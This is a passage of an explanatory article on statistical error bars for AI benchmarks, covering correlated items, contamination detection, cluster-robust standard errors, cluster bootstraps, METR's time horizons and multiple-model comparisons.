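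Correlated items can also cause errors in the detector. The repository test calculates its p-value as if the pieces of code were independent, but code from one repository often has a similar structure. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and remove near-identical pieces. In their validation, the test made almost no false detections on SWE-bench Verified, but on another benchmark it wrongly flagged up to 29% of the repositories that were absent from the training data. They attribute most of these errors to code that developers had copied from older repositories.

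Methods for detecting leaked questions can disagree widely about the same items. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) checked 513 MMLU questions in two ways. A web search found text matching the question, together with its correct answer, for 13.8% of them. The researchers also hid a word or a wrong answer option and asked six models to fill it in, and this test flagged an average of 72.5% of the questions per model.

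Both figures are poor estimates of leakage. The search covered only a few results per question, and a question can be online without being in a model's training data. A model can also often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. The web matches are somewhat grouped by subject. In six of the 57 subjects, at least four of the nine sampled questions matched, whereas random scatter would produce one or two such subjects. Reddy and Karmakar calculated, rather than measured, their estimate that contamination raised accuracy by about 4 points. They multiplied the accuracy by the share of matches and a fixed factor of 0.4.

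Comparing sources cannot reveal leakage that affects all of them equally. *The Recall Trap* (2026), a study of selecting code to show a model, tested whether memorization might explain its main result. If so, the effect should have been larger in more popular repositories, which models have probably seen more often. Its correlation with popularity was only about 0.12. But every repository in SWE-bench Verified is popular, so this check cannot rule out contamination common to all of them.

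Even a detector that misses only a few leaked items can leave a noticeable bias. In the earlier example with 100 groups, 20 of them leaked, suppose a detector finds 15 of the leaked groups and flags no clean ones. After the evaluator removes those 15, the expected score on the remaining 85 is still 52.9% instead of 50%. Items written after a model's training cutoff avoid most of this bias, but there are usually fewer of them. With 110 tasks and a pass rate of 17%, for instance, the 95% interval is about ±7 points even if all the tasks are independent.

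## Finding the groups and measuring their correlation

To widen an error bar by the right amount, an evaluator needs to know which items belong together and how strongly their results are correlated. Many benchmarks list their items without grouping them, so the evaluator has to infer the groups from the items' wording or from how models did on them. Both are weaker evidence than a record of where each item came from.

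### Recorded sources

The best evidence of which items belong together is an identifier that the developers stored with each item, such as its template, passage or seed question. For De Silva and colleagues' maintenance questions, it is the rule behind each question. Grouping by a stored identifier requires no similarity threshold, and because the identifier exists before anyone has seen a result, an evaluator has less room to pick the grouping that gives the narrowest interval.

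Test items often come from sources that themselves share a source. GSM-Symbolic's main version and two harder versions have 250 templates in all, which come from only 100 original questions. Grouping by template treats two or three templates from the same question as unrelated. Grouping by question allows for correlation between those templates as well as within each one, so it is the safer choice for a claim about school mathematics. More generally, the group should be the highest level whose members would be different if someone built the benchmark again. This leaves fewer groups, which makes ρ harder to estimate, but a finer grouping would leave out some of the correlation.

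Qiu (2026) ran into this problem in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. Qiu estimated ρ on some GSM-Symbolic templates to predict how much scores would vary on the others, and at first split the templates separately within each version. As a result, most of the original questions in the first part also appeared in the second part through another version. Splitting by original question instead barely changed ρ for the average success rate (from 0.73 to 0.74). For a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, ρ fell from 0.42 to 0.28. Some of that drop may be because the new split has fewer distinct questions.

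### Similar text

Without identifiers, a program can look for near-copies by cutting each item into overlapping strings of, say, ten characters and calculating the share of strings that two items have in common. Items made from the same template share long stretches of text, especially if the program first replaces names and numbers with placeholders. The method works well for duplicates and templates but misses most paraphrases and all translations.

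Embeddings can detect looser relationships between items. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so a question and its paraphrase should have similar embeddings even if they share few words. The evaluator still has to choose how similar two items must be to belong in the same group. A loose threshold may put every question about optics in one group, while a strict one may separate paraphrases.

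Items with similar meanings may also differ in difficulty. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict which of 41,871 items each of 12 language models would answer correctly. When they represented the items by embeddings instead of arbitrary identifiers, the network's accuracy fell slightly, from 80.0% to 78.1%. Information about an item's meaning did not improve the predictions, although 12 models are few for a test of this kind.

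### Similar results

The third method is to look for items on which the same models succeed and fail. Strong models do better than weak ones on most items, so nearly all items are correlated in this sense, and the first step is to remove the effect of overall ability. In educational testing, the usual tool is item response theory, which estimates an ability for each test taker and a difficulty for each item, and uses them to predict the chance of a right answer. Yen's Q3 statistic is the correlation across test takers between two items' residuals, which are the differences between actual and predicted results. If ability and difficulty explain everything the two items have in common, Q3 should be close to zero.

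*An item response theory evaluation of the Light and Spectroscopy Concept Inventory* (2017) reports that one pair of questions on a physics test had a Q3 of 0.51 because the second question built on the first. Another question had high Q3 values with several others for no clear reason. The conventional cutoff is 0.2, but *A Q3-Based Permutation Test for Assessing Local Independence* (2016) calls any fixed cutoff arbitrary because nobody knows how Q3 varies by chance.

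In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) calculated Q3 for five AI benchmarks, using at least 3,400 language models for each. The average Q3 was at most 0.011, and between 0.2% and 2.1% of item pairs exceeded a cutoff of 0.2 after adjusting for the average. They conclude that the items are independent enough for their purpose, estimating ability from a small selection of items.

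That conclusion does not carry over to error bars, for two reasons. First, a small share of correlated pairs can greatly increase the variance of a score. In the running example, only 0.9% of pairs share a template, yet the design effect is 3.7. Second, Q3 removes each item's difficulty. If a template is hard for every model, all its fillings get a high estimated difficulty and their Q3 can be zero, even though choosing that template lowers every model's score. Q3 detects only the part of the correlation that differs between models, so it is more relevant to the gap between two models than to the error bar on one score.

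Q3 also requires results from many models. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) used 29 models and 428 items from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but the correlations were unusable for the standard analysis of which items belong together. With 29 models, the correlation between two unrelated items has a standard deviation of about 0.19. If all 91,000 pairs of items were unrelated, roughly 15% of them, or about 13,000, would still exceed 0.2 by chance.

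The models should also differ from each other, because ten slightly modified copies of one model provide little more information than a single copy. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) picked 114 models so that the correlation between any two models' results was below 0.8.

Even a reliable correlation may not come from a shared source. Models that tend to answer "Yes" will do well on all the items where "Yes" is correct, so those items will be correlated. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026), which maps 5,761 reasoning items by the results of 1,348 models, therefore checks whether neighboring items have the same correct answer. *AI Cartography* (2026) shows mathematically that any unmeasured trait of the models, such as how well they follow a required format, can also make items correlate.

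### An early test on AI benchmarks

In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024), Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues were among the first to look for such patterns in AI benchmarks. They took about 1,000 to 1,200 items from each of four benchmarks and used the results of 8 to 14 language models to calculate how similar the results were for each pair of items. They then shuffled each model's results across the items, which leaves its average score unchanged, and repeated the calculation. On every benchmark, the real results were significantly more similar than the shuffled ones by at least some measures.

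The shuffle keeps each model's average score but not each item's difficulty. In the real data, most models fail the hard items and solve the easy ones, while in the shuffled data all items are about equally hard. A benchmark with easy and hard items could therefore fail this test even if no two items shared a source.

Siska and colleagues also gave the items random weights 100,000 times and found that a model's score could change by up to 10%. Independent items could produce a similar change, because drawing weights this way is equivalent to the Bayesian bootstrap, a standard method for estimating the naive standard error. With 1,200 independent items and a score of 75%, the lowest and highest of 100,000 such scores would be about 11 points apart. Other weightings, based on groups of items with similar results, moved some models by up to five ranks. One of these kept only one item from each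 group, and a smaller benchmark is noisier whether or not its items are correlated.

When they looked for causes, they found that items with similar wording had similar results only on CNN/Daily Mail, a test of summarizing news articles. On ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, the wording of the items had no significant relationship with the results. But ANLI includes people's notes on why a model gave a wrong answer, and items with similar notes had similar results. In several notes, for example, people wrote that the model could not do arithmetic. Two items can therefore be related because they require the same skill, and comparing their text would not reveal this.

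### Estimating ρ from a table of results

Once the evaluator has chosen the groups, they can estimate ρ from a single model's results. The table shows invented results for five templates with four fillings each, where 1 is a correct answer.

| Template | Filling 1 | Filling 2 | Filling 3 | Filling 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
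| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

The five averages have a variance of 0.106. Some of this is chance, since averages of four results would vary even if all templates were equally hard. The variance of results within templates is 0.167, so chance accounts for 0.167/4, or 0.042. The remaining 0.065 is the estimated variance between groups, and

ρ = 0.065/(0.065 + 0.167) = 0.28.

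For groups of m items, the same calculation is

ρ = (B − W)/[B + (m − 1)W],

where W is the variance within groups and B is m times the variance of the group averages. Medical researchers use this formula for patients who share a clinic. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* applies it to yes-or-no outcomes too, such as whether a patient had a foot examination.

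With so few groups, a single answer can change the estimate a lot. ρ would be 0.08 if the model had solved one more filling of template E, and 0.56 if it had solved one fewer. More groups make the estimate more precise. For groups of ten items and a true ρ of 0.3, a standard approximation, which is rough for right-or-wrong results, gives a 95% range of about 0.22 to 0.38 with 100 groups but 0.05 to 0.55 with ten groups. The corresponding design effects run from 3.0 to 4.4 with 100 groups and from about 1.4 to 6 with ten groups. Adding more fillings per template would help much less than adding new templates.

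Medical trials that assign whole clinics to a treatment have the same difficulty. Eldridge, Costelloe and colleagues (2015) concluded in *How big should the pilot study for my cluster randomised trial be?* that pilot studies are usually too small to estimate ρ precisely enough to plan the main trial.

An estimate also applies only to the model that produced the results. Qiu calculated ρ for 129 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, using repositories as groups. The median was 0.034, and the middle 90% of submissions ranged from 0.007 to 0.073. With groups of 20 tasks, that range corresponds to design effects from 1.1 to 2.4. Some of the spread is estimation error, since there are only 12 repositories. Real differences between models are also likely, because one model may do far better on Django than on the other repositories, while another does about equally well on all of them.

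The success rate affects ρ, as *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* notes for yes-or-no outcomes in medicine. The scoring rule also affects ρ, which is why Qiu's estimates for the two GSM-Symbolic scores differ so much. The estimate of 0.74 is for scores averaged over 16 attempts. Averaging reduces the noise between runs, so ρ for single attempts would be lower.

### Inferring the number of groups

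In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute (2026) group items using both their text and the test results, so they don't need a record of each item's source. They first tested whether the items in 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks cluster by meaning. They converted the items to embeddings and calculated the Hopkins statistic, which compares the distance from an item to its nearest neighbor with the distance from a random point to the nearest item. The statistic is about 0.5 for items scattered at random and approaches 1 for tight clusters. It ranged from 0.61 for the copyright part of HarmBench, a safety benchmark, to 0.90 for the world history questions in MMLU. GSM8K had 0.71 and HumanEval 0.64.

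Values above 0.5 are weak evidence of shared sources. The random points are spread evenly over the range of the embeddings, unlike real sentences, so almost any collection of questions would probably exceed 0.5. Independently written questions on the same subject would be a better comparison. The lowest value is also odd, because Llewellyn and colleagues say the groups in HarmBench's copyright part are well separated when plotted.

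Their correction uses a Bayesian model, which starts from a range of plausible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data. For a test with n items, it works as follows:

1. Draw a number of groups, S, from a distribution centered near n/2.
2. Divide the items into S groups by the similarity of their embeddings.
3. Assume that all items in a group have the same chance of success, and draw a plausible value of that chance from the group's results.
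4. Average the chances over the S groups, counting each group equally.
5. Repeat this many times, giving more weight to the groupings that best explain the results.

Llewellyn and colleagues applied this to four sets of attack prompts from Garak, a program that scans language models for weaknesses. They ran each prompt 25 times on two small open models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B. There were 1.3 to 5.6 times as many prompts as inferred groups. They interpret this ratio as the factor by which ordinary methods overstate the number of independent samples.

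This factor assumes that a group of prompts provides no more information than a single prompt (ρ = 1). With 5.6 prompts per group and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect would be only 2.4. The upper figure may also be unstable. The smallest of the four sets has 36 prompts, so a factor of 5.6 would mean about six groups. The method's starting distribution produces seven or fewer groups only about once in a thousand draws, so about ten of 10,000 draws would determine the result. Such draws would be even rarer in the larger sets.

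The groups do contain real information. When Llewellyn and colleagues held back a fifth of the prompts at a time and predicted their results, grouping by embeddings reduced the average error by between 4% and 73%. Garak's prompts are often variations on one attack, so similar text is a better sign of a shared source there than on ANLI. But the researchers spread each human-labeled group over all five parts, so most held-back prompts had close relatives among the rest. The test therefore shows that the groups help predict results on more prompts of the same kinds, but not how well the method would work on new kinds of attack.

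### Why the corrected intervals can be too narrow

A correction for correlated items should usually widen the interval, but Mamba's interval narrows on one of the four sets, which is designed to make a model output control codes for a computer terminal. The naive interval for Mamba's success rate on that set is 0.22 to 0.40, and the corrected one is 0.24 to 0.28.

The intervals from Llewellyn and colleagues' Bayesian model are narrow mainly because all three versions average over the groups in hand and include no variance from drawing other groups. Even with every prompt as its own group, the interval was only 0.31 to 0.32. With groups labeled by people, both ends rounded to 0.20. The naive interval has its faults, but it does allow for a different choice of prompts.

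Suppose 60 prompts form 12 equal groups, and the success rate varies across groups with a standard deviation of 30 points. If the claim is about attacks of this general type, the 12 groups are a sample, and the 95% interval is ±17 points. If the 12 groups are the whole population and all prompts in a group are equally hard, the only uncertainty left is noise between runs. With 25 runs per prompt, or 1,500 answers in total, the interval is then at most ±2.5 points.

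Assuming that all prompts in a group are equally difficult narrows the interval further, because it treats 25 runs of each of five prompts as 125 independent results. If the true success rates of prompts within a group had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, choosing different prompts from the same groups would by itself add ±5 points of uncertainty.

The corrected intervals are therefore closer to intervals for benchmark accuracy. An evaluator could still use the inferred groups to calculate an interval for generalized accuracy, but would have to base it on the variation between groups.

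The method also changes what the score measures, because each group counts equally however many prompts it has. On the control-code test, Mamba's score fell from 0.31 to 0.26 and Pythia's rose from 0.21 to 0.24, so the gap between them shrank from 10 points to 2. With the human-labeled groups, Mamba's score fell to 0.20. Equal weights make sense if each group stands for one weakness and all weaknesses matter equally. If some kinds of attack are more common in practice and the benchmark reflects this, equal weights remove useful information.

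De Silva and colleagues report scores calculated in three ways. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.4% when every question counted equally, 75.9% when every rule counted equally, and 75.3% when they averaged the rules within each type of equipment and then averaged the types. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 76.6%, 75.0% and 72.0% respectively, and dropped from second place to third on the last measure.

### Groups that are not sources

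Almost any sensible grouping will explain some of the variance in results. Suppose a benchmark has ten subjects with 100 independently written items each, and a model has a 95% chance of answering each item correctly in five subjects and a 55% chance in the other five. Its expected score is 75%. With subjects as the groups, the formula gives a ρ of about 0.23, a design effect of 24 and an interval of ±13 points.

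If every new version of the benchmark has 100 items on each of the same ten subjects, the correct interval is ±2.4 points. The ±13 interval is correct if the claim is about a wider range of subjects and these ten are a random sample of them. We can't choose between the two intervals by estimating ρ. Qiu found a ρ of 0.40 on MATH-500 by grouping problems by subject and difficulty level, neither of which is a shared source.

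Qiu advises fixing the mix of subjects and difficulty first, then estimating ρ for the groups that would still vary. On SWE-bench Verified, adjusting for task difficulty reduced the median ρ for repositories from 0.034 to 0.012. The lower figure is appropriate if every version of the test would have the same proportions of easy and hard tasks. But the adjustment may remove too much correlation for a claim about programming in other repositories. If tasks from one repository tend to be hard because its code is complicated, that shared difficulty contributes to the error from the choice of repositories.

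## Error bars that allow for groups

The design effect formula requires a value of ρ, which is often hard to estimate. An evaluator who knows which group each item belongs to can instead calculate the standard error directly from the item scores.

### The cluster-robust standard error

Miller recommends the cluster-robust standard error. For a benchmark score, the calculation has four steps:

1. Subtract the overall score from each item's score to get the item's deviation.
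2. Add up the deviations within each group.
3. Square each group's total and add up the squares.
4. Divide by n², where n is the number of items, and take the square root.

Suppose six items form three groups of two. A model gets both items right in the first two groups and both wrong in the third, so its score is 4/6, or 0.667. Each right answer deviates from the score by 1/3 and each wrong answer by −2/3. The deviations in each group add up to 2/3, 2/3 and −4/3, and the squares of these totals add up to 24/9. Dividing by 36, the square of the number of items, and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.272.

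The naive formula gives a standard error of √(0.667 × 0.333/6), or 0.192. The corrected variance is 0.074 and the naive variance is 0.037, so the design effect is 0.074/0.037, or 2. The earlier formula gives the same result for groups of two that always agree: 1 + (2 − 1) × 1 = 2.

If the model had instead got one item right in each of the first two groups and both right in the third, its score and naive standard error would be the same. But deviations of opposite sign would partly cancel within each of the first two groups, so the group totals would be −1/3, −1/3 and 2/3, and the corrected standard error would be only 0.136. With so few groups, such a low value could easily be due to chance.

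Miller writes the formula in an equivalent form that starts with the naive variance and adds the product of the deviations for every pair of different items in the same group, divided by n². If the items in a group are unrelated, these products average about zero, and the correction has little effect.

The groups do not have to be equal in size or equally correlated. The formula also works for fractional scores, such as the word-overlap measure on DROP, for which √(p(1 − p)/n) tends to give too wide an interval. Miller points out that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models used √(p(1 − p)/n) for all its scores. Its intervals were therefore too wide for some benchmarks, and probably too narrow for reading tests with shared passages.

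Grouping by template also accounts for the correlation between repeated runs of one item, because all those runs contribute to the same template's total. But the formula requires many groups, and three would be far too few for a real benchmark.

### Resampling whole groups

The bootstrap estimates an error bar by simulation. A program draws a new set of items at random from the existing ones, putting each item back before drawing the next, so some items appear several times and others not at all. It recalculates the score, then repeats this thousands of times. The standard deviation of these scores is the standard error, and the range covering the middle 95% of them is the 95% interval.

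The cluster bootstrap draws whole groups and keeps all the items in each, because drawing single items would treat them as independent. In the six-item example, it draws three groups each time, and the score depends on how often the third group comes up. The score is 100% with probability 8/27, 67% with probability 12/27, 33% with probability 6/27 and 0% with probability 1/27. The standard deviation of these scores is 0.272, which matches the formula. Drawing six single items gives 0.192.

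Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a simple average, since the formula is quicker. Bootstrapping is more useful for measures that have no simple formula.

### METR's time horizons

One such measure is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model has a 50% chance of success. METR estimates it by fitting a curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length and finding where the curve crosses 50%.

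Version 1.1 of its test suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These tasks fall into about 80 families, each with 1 to 20 similar tasks. A model typically attempts each task eight times.

METR's bootstrap resamples task families, then tasks within each drawn family, then attempts at each drawn task, and fits the curve again. Attempts at the same task usually have the same result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had an even chance of success on the mixed tasks, ρ between attempts at the same task would be 0.67, and any number of attempts at one task would be worth at most 1.5 independent ones.

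Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result. If the attempts had been independent, with success rates that depended only on task length, the figure would have been about 60%.

Resampling the lower layers as well tends to make an interval slightly too wide. Families already differ partly because of chance variation in their tasks and attempts, so resampling the tasks and attempts counts some of that variation twice. In the running example, resampling templates alone gives ±5.2 points, while resampling templates and then items gives about ±5.6.

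METR also weights each task by 1 divided by the square root of its family's size. Each task in a family of 16 has a weight of 1/4, so the family counts as much as four single-task families. It would count as much as 16 of them if all tasks had equal weight, and as much as one if all families did. Nguyen and Fithian explain that equal task weights describe performance on a randomly chosen task, and equal family weights describe performance on a randomly chosen family. METR's weights are a compromise between the two.

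The weights also affect precision. For a simple average, the most precise weight for a family of m tasks is proportional to m/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. This equals METR's weight of √m when ρ is 1/(√m + 1), or 0.33 for families of four and 0.2 for families of 16. In practice the choice of weights matters little, since METR found that removing them changed its results by less than 10%. The correction to the error bar comes from resampling families, not from the weights.

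The table shows estimates in minutes, with 95% intervals, from METR's announcement of version 1.1. The intervals often run from half the estimate to twice the estimate.

| Model | Version 1.0 (170 tasks) | Version 1.1 (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

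The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell mainly because the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, could do most of the longer tasks too, so few were left to show where its ability ended. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

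A handful of tasks strongly influenced that estimate. METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks and keeps the rest private, so it checked whether models did better on the public ones. Removing the public tasks usually changed a model's time horizon by no more than 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Five public tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, caused most of the drop. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR found no sign of memorization in simple checks. METR suspects that Claude Opus 4.6 is especially good at optimization problems like these.

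The lower figure is still well inside the published interval, so the bootstrap reasonably reflected how much the choice of tasks mattered. Judging by the task names, each RE-Bench task seems to be its own family, so METR gives it full weight and draws it independently of the others. But if one skill helps with all five, they are partly a group, and the bootstrap may have understated the effect of task choice.

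The bootstrap also can't detect errors in parts of the analysis that stay the same in every round, such as the shape of the curve and the human time for each task, which METR treats as known. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for models, and allowing for this moved some models' time horizons outside METR's intervals. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including uncertainty about the human times widens the intervals by 14%. A systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3.

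By May 2026, METR was warning that version 1.1 gave unreliable estimates above 16 hours. That November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Longer tasks should help set an upper limit on estimates for the strongest models, provided the tasks come from enough different families.

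### Comparing two models

When two models take the same test, the evaluator can subtract one model's score from the other's on each item and apply the four steps to the differences. This gives the gap between the models' scores a standard error that allows for groups.

Subtracting one model's score from the other's removes the difficulty they share. If a template is too hard for both models, every difference on it is zero, and it no longer matters how many such templates the benchmark includes. But a template may suit one model better than the other, perhaps because only one can handle percentages. That model will then tend to score higher on all ten fillings, so the differences are still correlated.

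Suppose two models each score about 75% on the running example and have a ρ of 0.3. If they took tests with different templates, the gap between their scores would have a standard error of 3.7 points. Now suppose they take the same test, their success rates on the templates have a correlation of 0.8, and their results are otherwise unrelated. The item-by-item differences between their results then have a ρ of 0.08 and a design effect of 1.7. The standard error of the gap is 1.7 points if the evaluator ignores the groups and 2.2 points if the evaluator corrects for them.

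The correction widens the interval for a 4-point lead from 0.7 to 7.3 points to −0.3 to 8.3 points, so the lead is no longer significant. If the models found exactly the same templates hard, the differences would be uncorrelated and no correction would be needed. If their strengths were unrelated, ρ for the differences would be 0.3, as it is for a single score.

Miller invents an example with two models, Galleon and Dreadnought. On the translated problems of MGSM, Dreadnought leads 78.0% to 75.3%. Four intervals for this lead follow from his figures.

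| Method | Standard error | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, groups ignored | 1.2 points | 0.4 to 5.0 |
| Item-by-item differences, groups ignored | about 1.0 | 0.8 to 4.6 |
| Separate scores, grouped by problem | 2.2 | −1.6 to 7.0 |
| Item-by-item differences, grouped by problem | 1.7 | −0.7 to 6.1 |

The lead is significant under both methods that ignore the groups, but under neither method that allows for them. The models are fictional, though their individual standard errors are close to those Miller measured for real models on MGSM.

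Ignoring groups changes whether a gap counts as statistically significant when the gap is between 1.96 and 1.96 × √deff naive standard errors, where deff is the design effect for the differences. Here deff is about 3, so the range runs from 1.96 to roughly 3.4. Dreadnought's lead is about 2.8 naive standard errors, which falls within that range.

An evaluator who has only the two published scores can combine their standard errors with the correlation between the models' results:

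SE(gap)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × SE(A) × SE(B) × correlation.

With grouped items, this formula requires the correlation between the models' group totals, which may differ from the correlation between their results on single items. Calculating the standard error directly from the differences avoids this problem.

Published intervals for single models can also mislead readers about gaps between models. METR resamples separately for each model, so its intervals don't reflect shared difficulty. The time horizons of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 may therefore be distinguishable even though their intervals overlap a lot. Thomas Kwa of METR notes that the uncertainty is a bit smaller for comparisons, because models' results are correlated. An evaluator could measure the uncertainty in a comparison by drawing the same families for both models in each round of the bootstrap and calculating the ratio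 of their time horizons.

Groups are easy to forget at this stage. When METR moved its tests to new software, it compared five models' scores on each task under the old and new systems. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under the old one. METR describes this as a paired test across tasks, with no adjustment for task families, although a change of software could easily affect similar tasks in the same way.

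### Comparing many models

A leaderboard with six models has 15 pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level raises the chance of at least one false finding well above 5%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports a simulation in which four equally good models answered 400 questions. At least one of the six pairs differed significantly in 19% of trials.

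The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. It reduced the rate of false findings to 4%. Holm's method, which is slightly less strict, compares the smallest of 15 p-values with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14 and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. Mandujano Reyes recommends first running a single test of whether the models differ at all.

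Mandujano Reyes used real results from six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 14 subjects. The models scored between 23.8% and 29.1%. Of the 15 pairs of models, five differed significantly before correction and three after correction with either method.

Mandujano Reyes also analyzed all six models together, using a mixed model that splits each result into an overall average, separate effects of the language model, subject and question, and a remainder. With the subject effect but no question effect, the standard error of a gap was 1.57 points. Adding the question effect removed the difficulty that the models share and reduced the standard error to 1.30, close to the 1.28 or so from item-by-item differences. Only two pairs were then significant after the Bonferroni correction. The third had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the threshold of 0.0033.

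Mandujano Reyes presents this as a generalization of Miller's method for grouped items, but it leaves out the correlation that matters most for comparisons, because it has no term that lets one language model be better than another at a particular group of items. The subject effect is the same for every language model, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The F statistic for the test of whether the models differ is 4.45 with or without the subject effect.

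This omission does little harm in the MMLU-Pro example, because the sample kept the subjects in fixed proportions, so they are not a source of sampling error. On a templated benchmark, it would make the intervals for gaps between models too narrow. The evaluator could correct this by adding a separate effect for each combination of model and template. A simpler option is to calculate a cluster-robust standard error for the differences between each pair of models and apply Holm's method to the resulting p-values.

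Mixed models can also fail without warning. In another simulation, Mandujano Reyes fitted one to right-or-wrong results with weak correlation within groups, and it estimated the variation between groups as zero. An evaluator might conclude from this that the items were independent. Mandujano Reyes switched to the cluster-robust formula. With 250 groups, its standard errors averaged 1.4 to 2.1 times the naive ones, depending on the group size and the strength of the correlation.

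### Comparing across benchmarks

Companies often report a new model's results on many benchmarks, and readers may just count how many it wins. In Miller's example, Dreadnought beats Galleon on two of three benchmarks, MGSM and HumanEval, but neither lead is significant. Galleon's 2.5-point lead on MATH is significant. On average across the three benchmarks, Dreadnought leads by 1.1 points, with an interval of ±1.8 if the benchmarks are independent.

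Many benchmarks are not independent because they share sources. MATH-500 is a subset of MATH, and GSM-Symbolic and MGSM both use questions from GSM8K. A model that happens to do well on certain GSM8K questions may therefore score higher on all three benchmarks that use them. By the design effect formula, five equally precise benchmarks whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide only as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

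Version 1.1 of METR's suite kept 155 of the 170 tasks in version 1.0, revising 53 of them, and added 73 new ones. If the tasks were independent and the scores simple averages, the sampling errors of the two versions would have a correlation of 0.79 (155/√(170 × 228)). Scores from the two versions would then typically differ by about half as much as scores from two suites of the same sizes with no tasks in common.

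METR reports that the new time horizons mostly fall within the old intervals. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because those intervals describe how much the estimates would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. METR makes the same point about its estimate of the doubling time of time horizons since 2023, which fell from 165 days to 131. It thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

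An evaluator can correct the error bar on a suite average for shared sources by giving related items the same group label across all the benchmarks. The evaluator multiplies each item's deviation from its benchmark's score by the item's weight in the suite average, and adds up the results within each group. The evaluator then squares the group totals, adds the squares and takes the square root to get the standard error. Suppose one benchmark has 100 independent questions, another has translations of the same questions, and a model scores 75% on both. The average has an interval of ±6.0 points if the benchmarks are independent, but ±6.8 if scores on a question and its translation have a correlation of 0.28, the value for MGSM.

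Benchmarks can also be related because they require the same skills. This is harder to correct for, since two benchmarks' scores can be highly correlated across many models just because strong models do well on both, even if the sampling errors are uncorrelated. How much shared skills matter depends on the claim. Ten independent programming benchmarks are ten good pieces of evidence about programming, but they cover only one kind of work. Kwa reports that models' time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve viewing and operating a computer screen than on software and research tasks.

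### Software

Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, reports the naive standard error by default. Its standard-error function can account for groups if the user stores a group label with each item and specifies which label the function should use.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that includes a cluster bootstrap. The library's standard input is a table with one row per result, listing the item, model and score, and optionally the benchmark subset and run number. The table has no column for the template or passage, so the user has to supply that separately.

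The library's tests for comparing two models do not use groups. Its main test estimates how often a gap as large as the observed one would occur if the two models were interchangeable, by repeatedly reversing the signs of the items' differences at random. With grouped items, the test should reverse all the signs in a group together, because otherwise it destroys the correlation within groups and makes the observed gap look more unusual than it is.

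Chandrahas used the library to compare nine models on MMLU and found that three of the eight gaps between neighboring models were not significant after Holm's correction. Only the models' overall scores were available, so the analysis treated the results as independent. Chandrahas argues that with item-level results, the number of nonsignificant gaps could only fall, because subtracting scores item by item would remove shared difficulty. This is true only if these item-by-item differences are independent. If some MMLU questions share sources, the number could also rise.

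General statistics packages can also calculate the correction. Miller derives the formula from a regression with no explanatory variables, which estimates only the average. An evaluator can therefore run this regression on the item scores, or on the differences between two models' scores, and request standard errors clustered by source. Packages often add a small adjustment for the number of groups, so the result may be slightly larger than the one from the four steps.

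All of these tools need a group label for every item, and readers can't check a correction without those labels. Miller suggests publishing the number of groups next to the number of items. For comparisons between two models, he recommends reporting the gap in scores, its standard error and the correlation between the models' results. If developers also release the label and score of every item, others can try a different grouping.

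## When there are few groups

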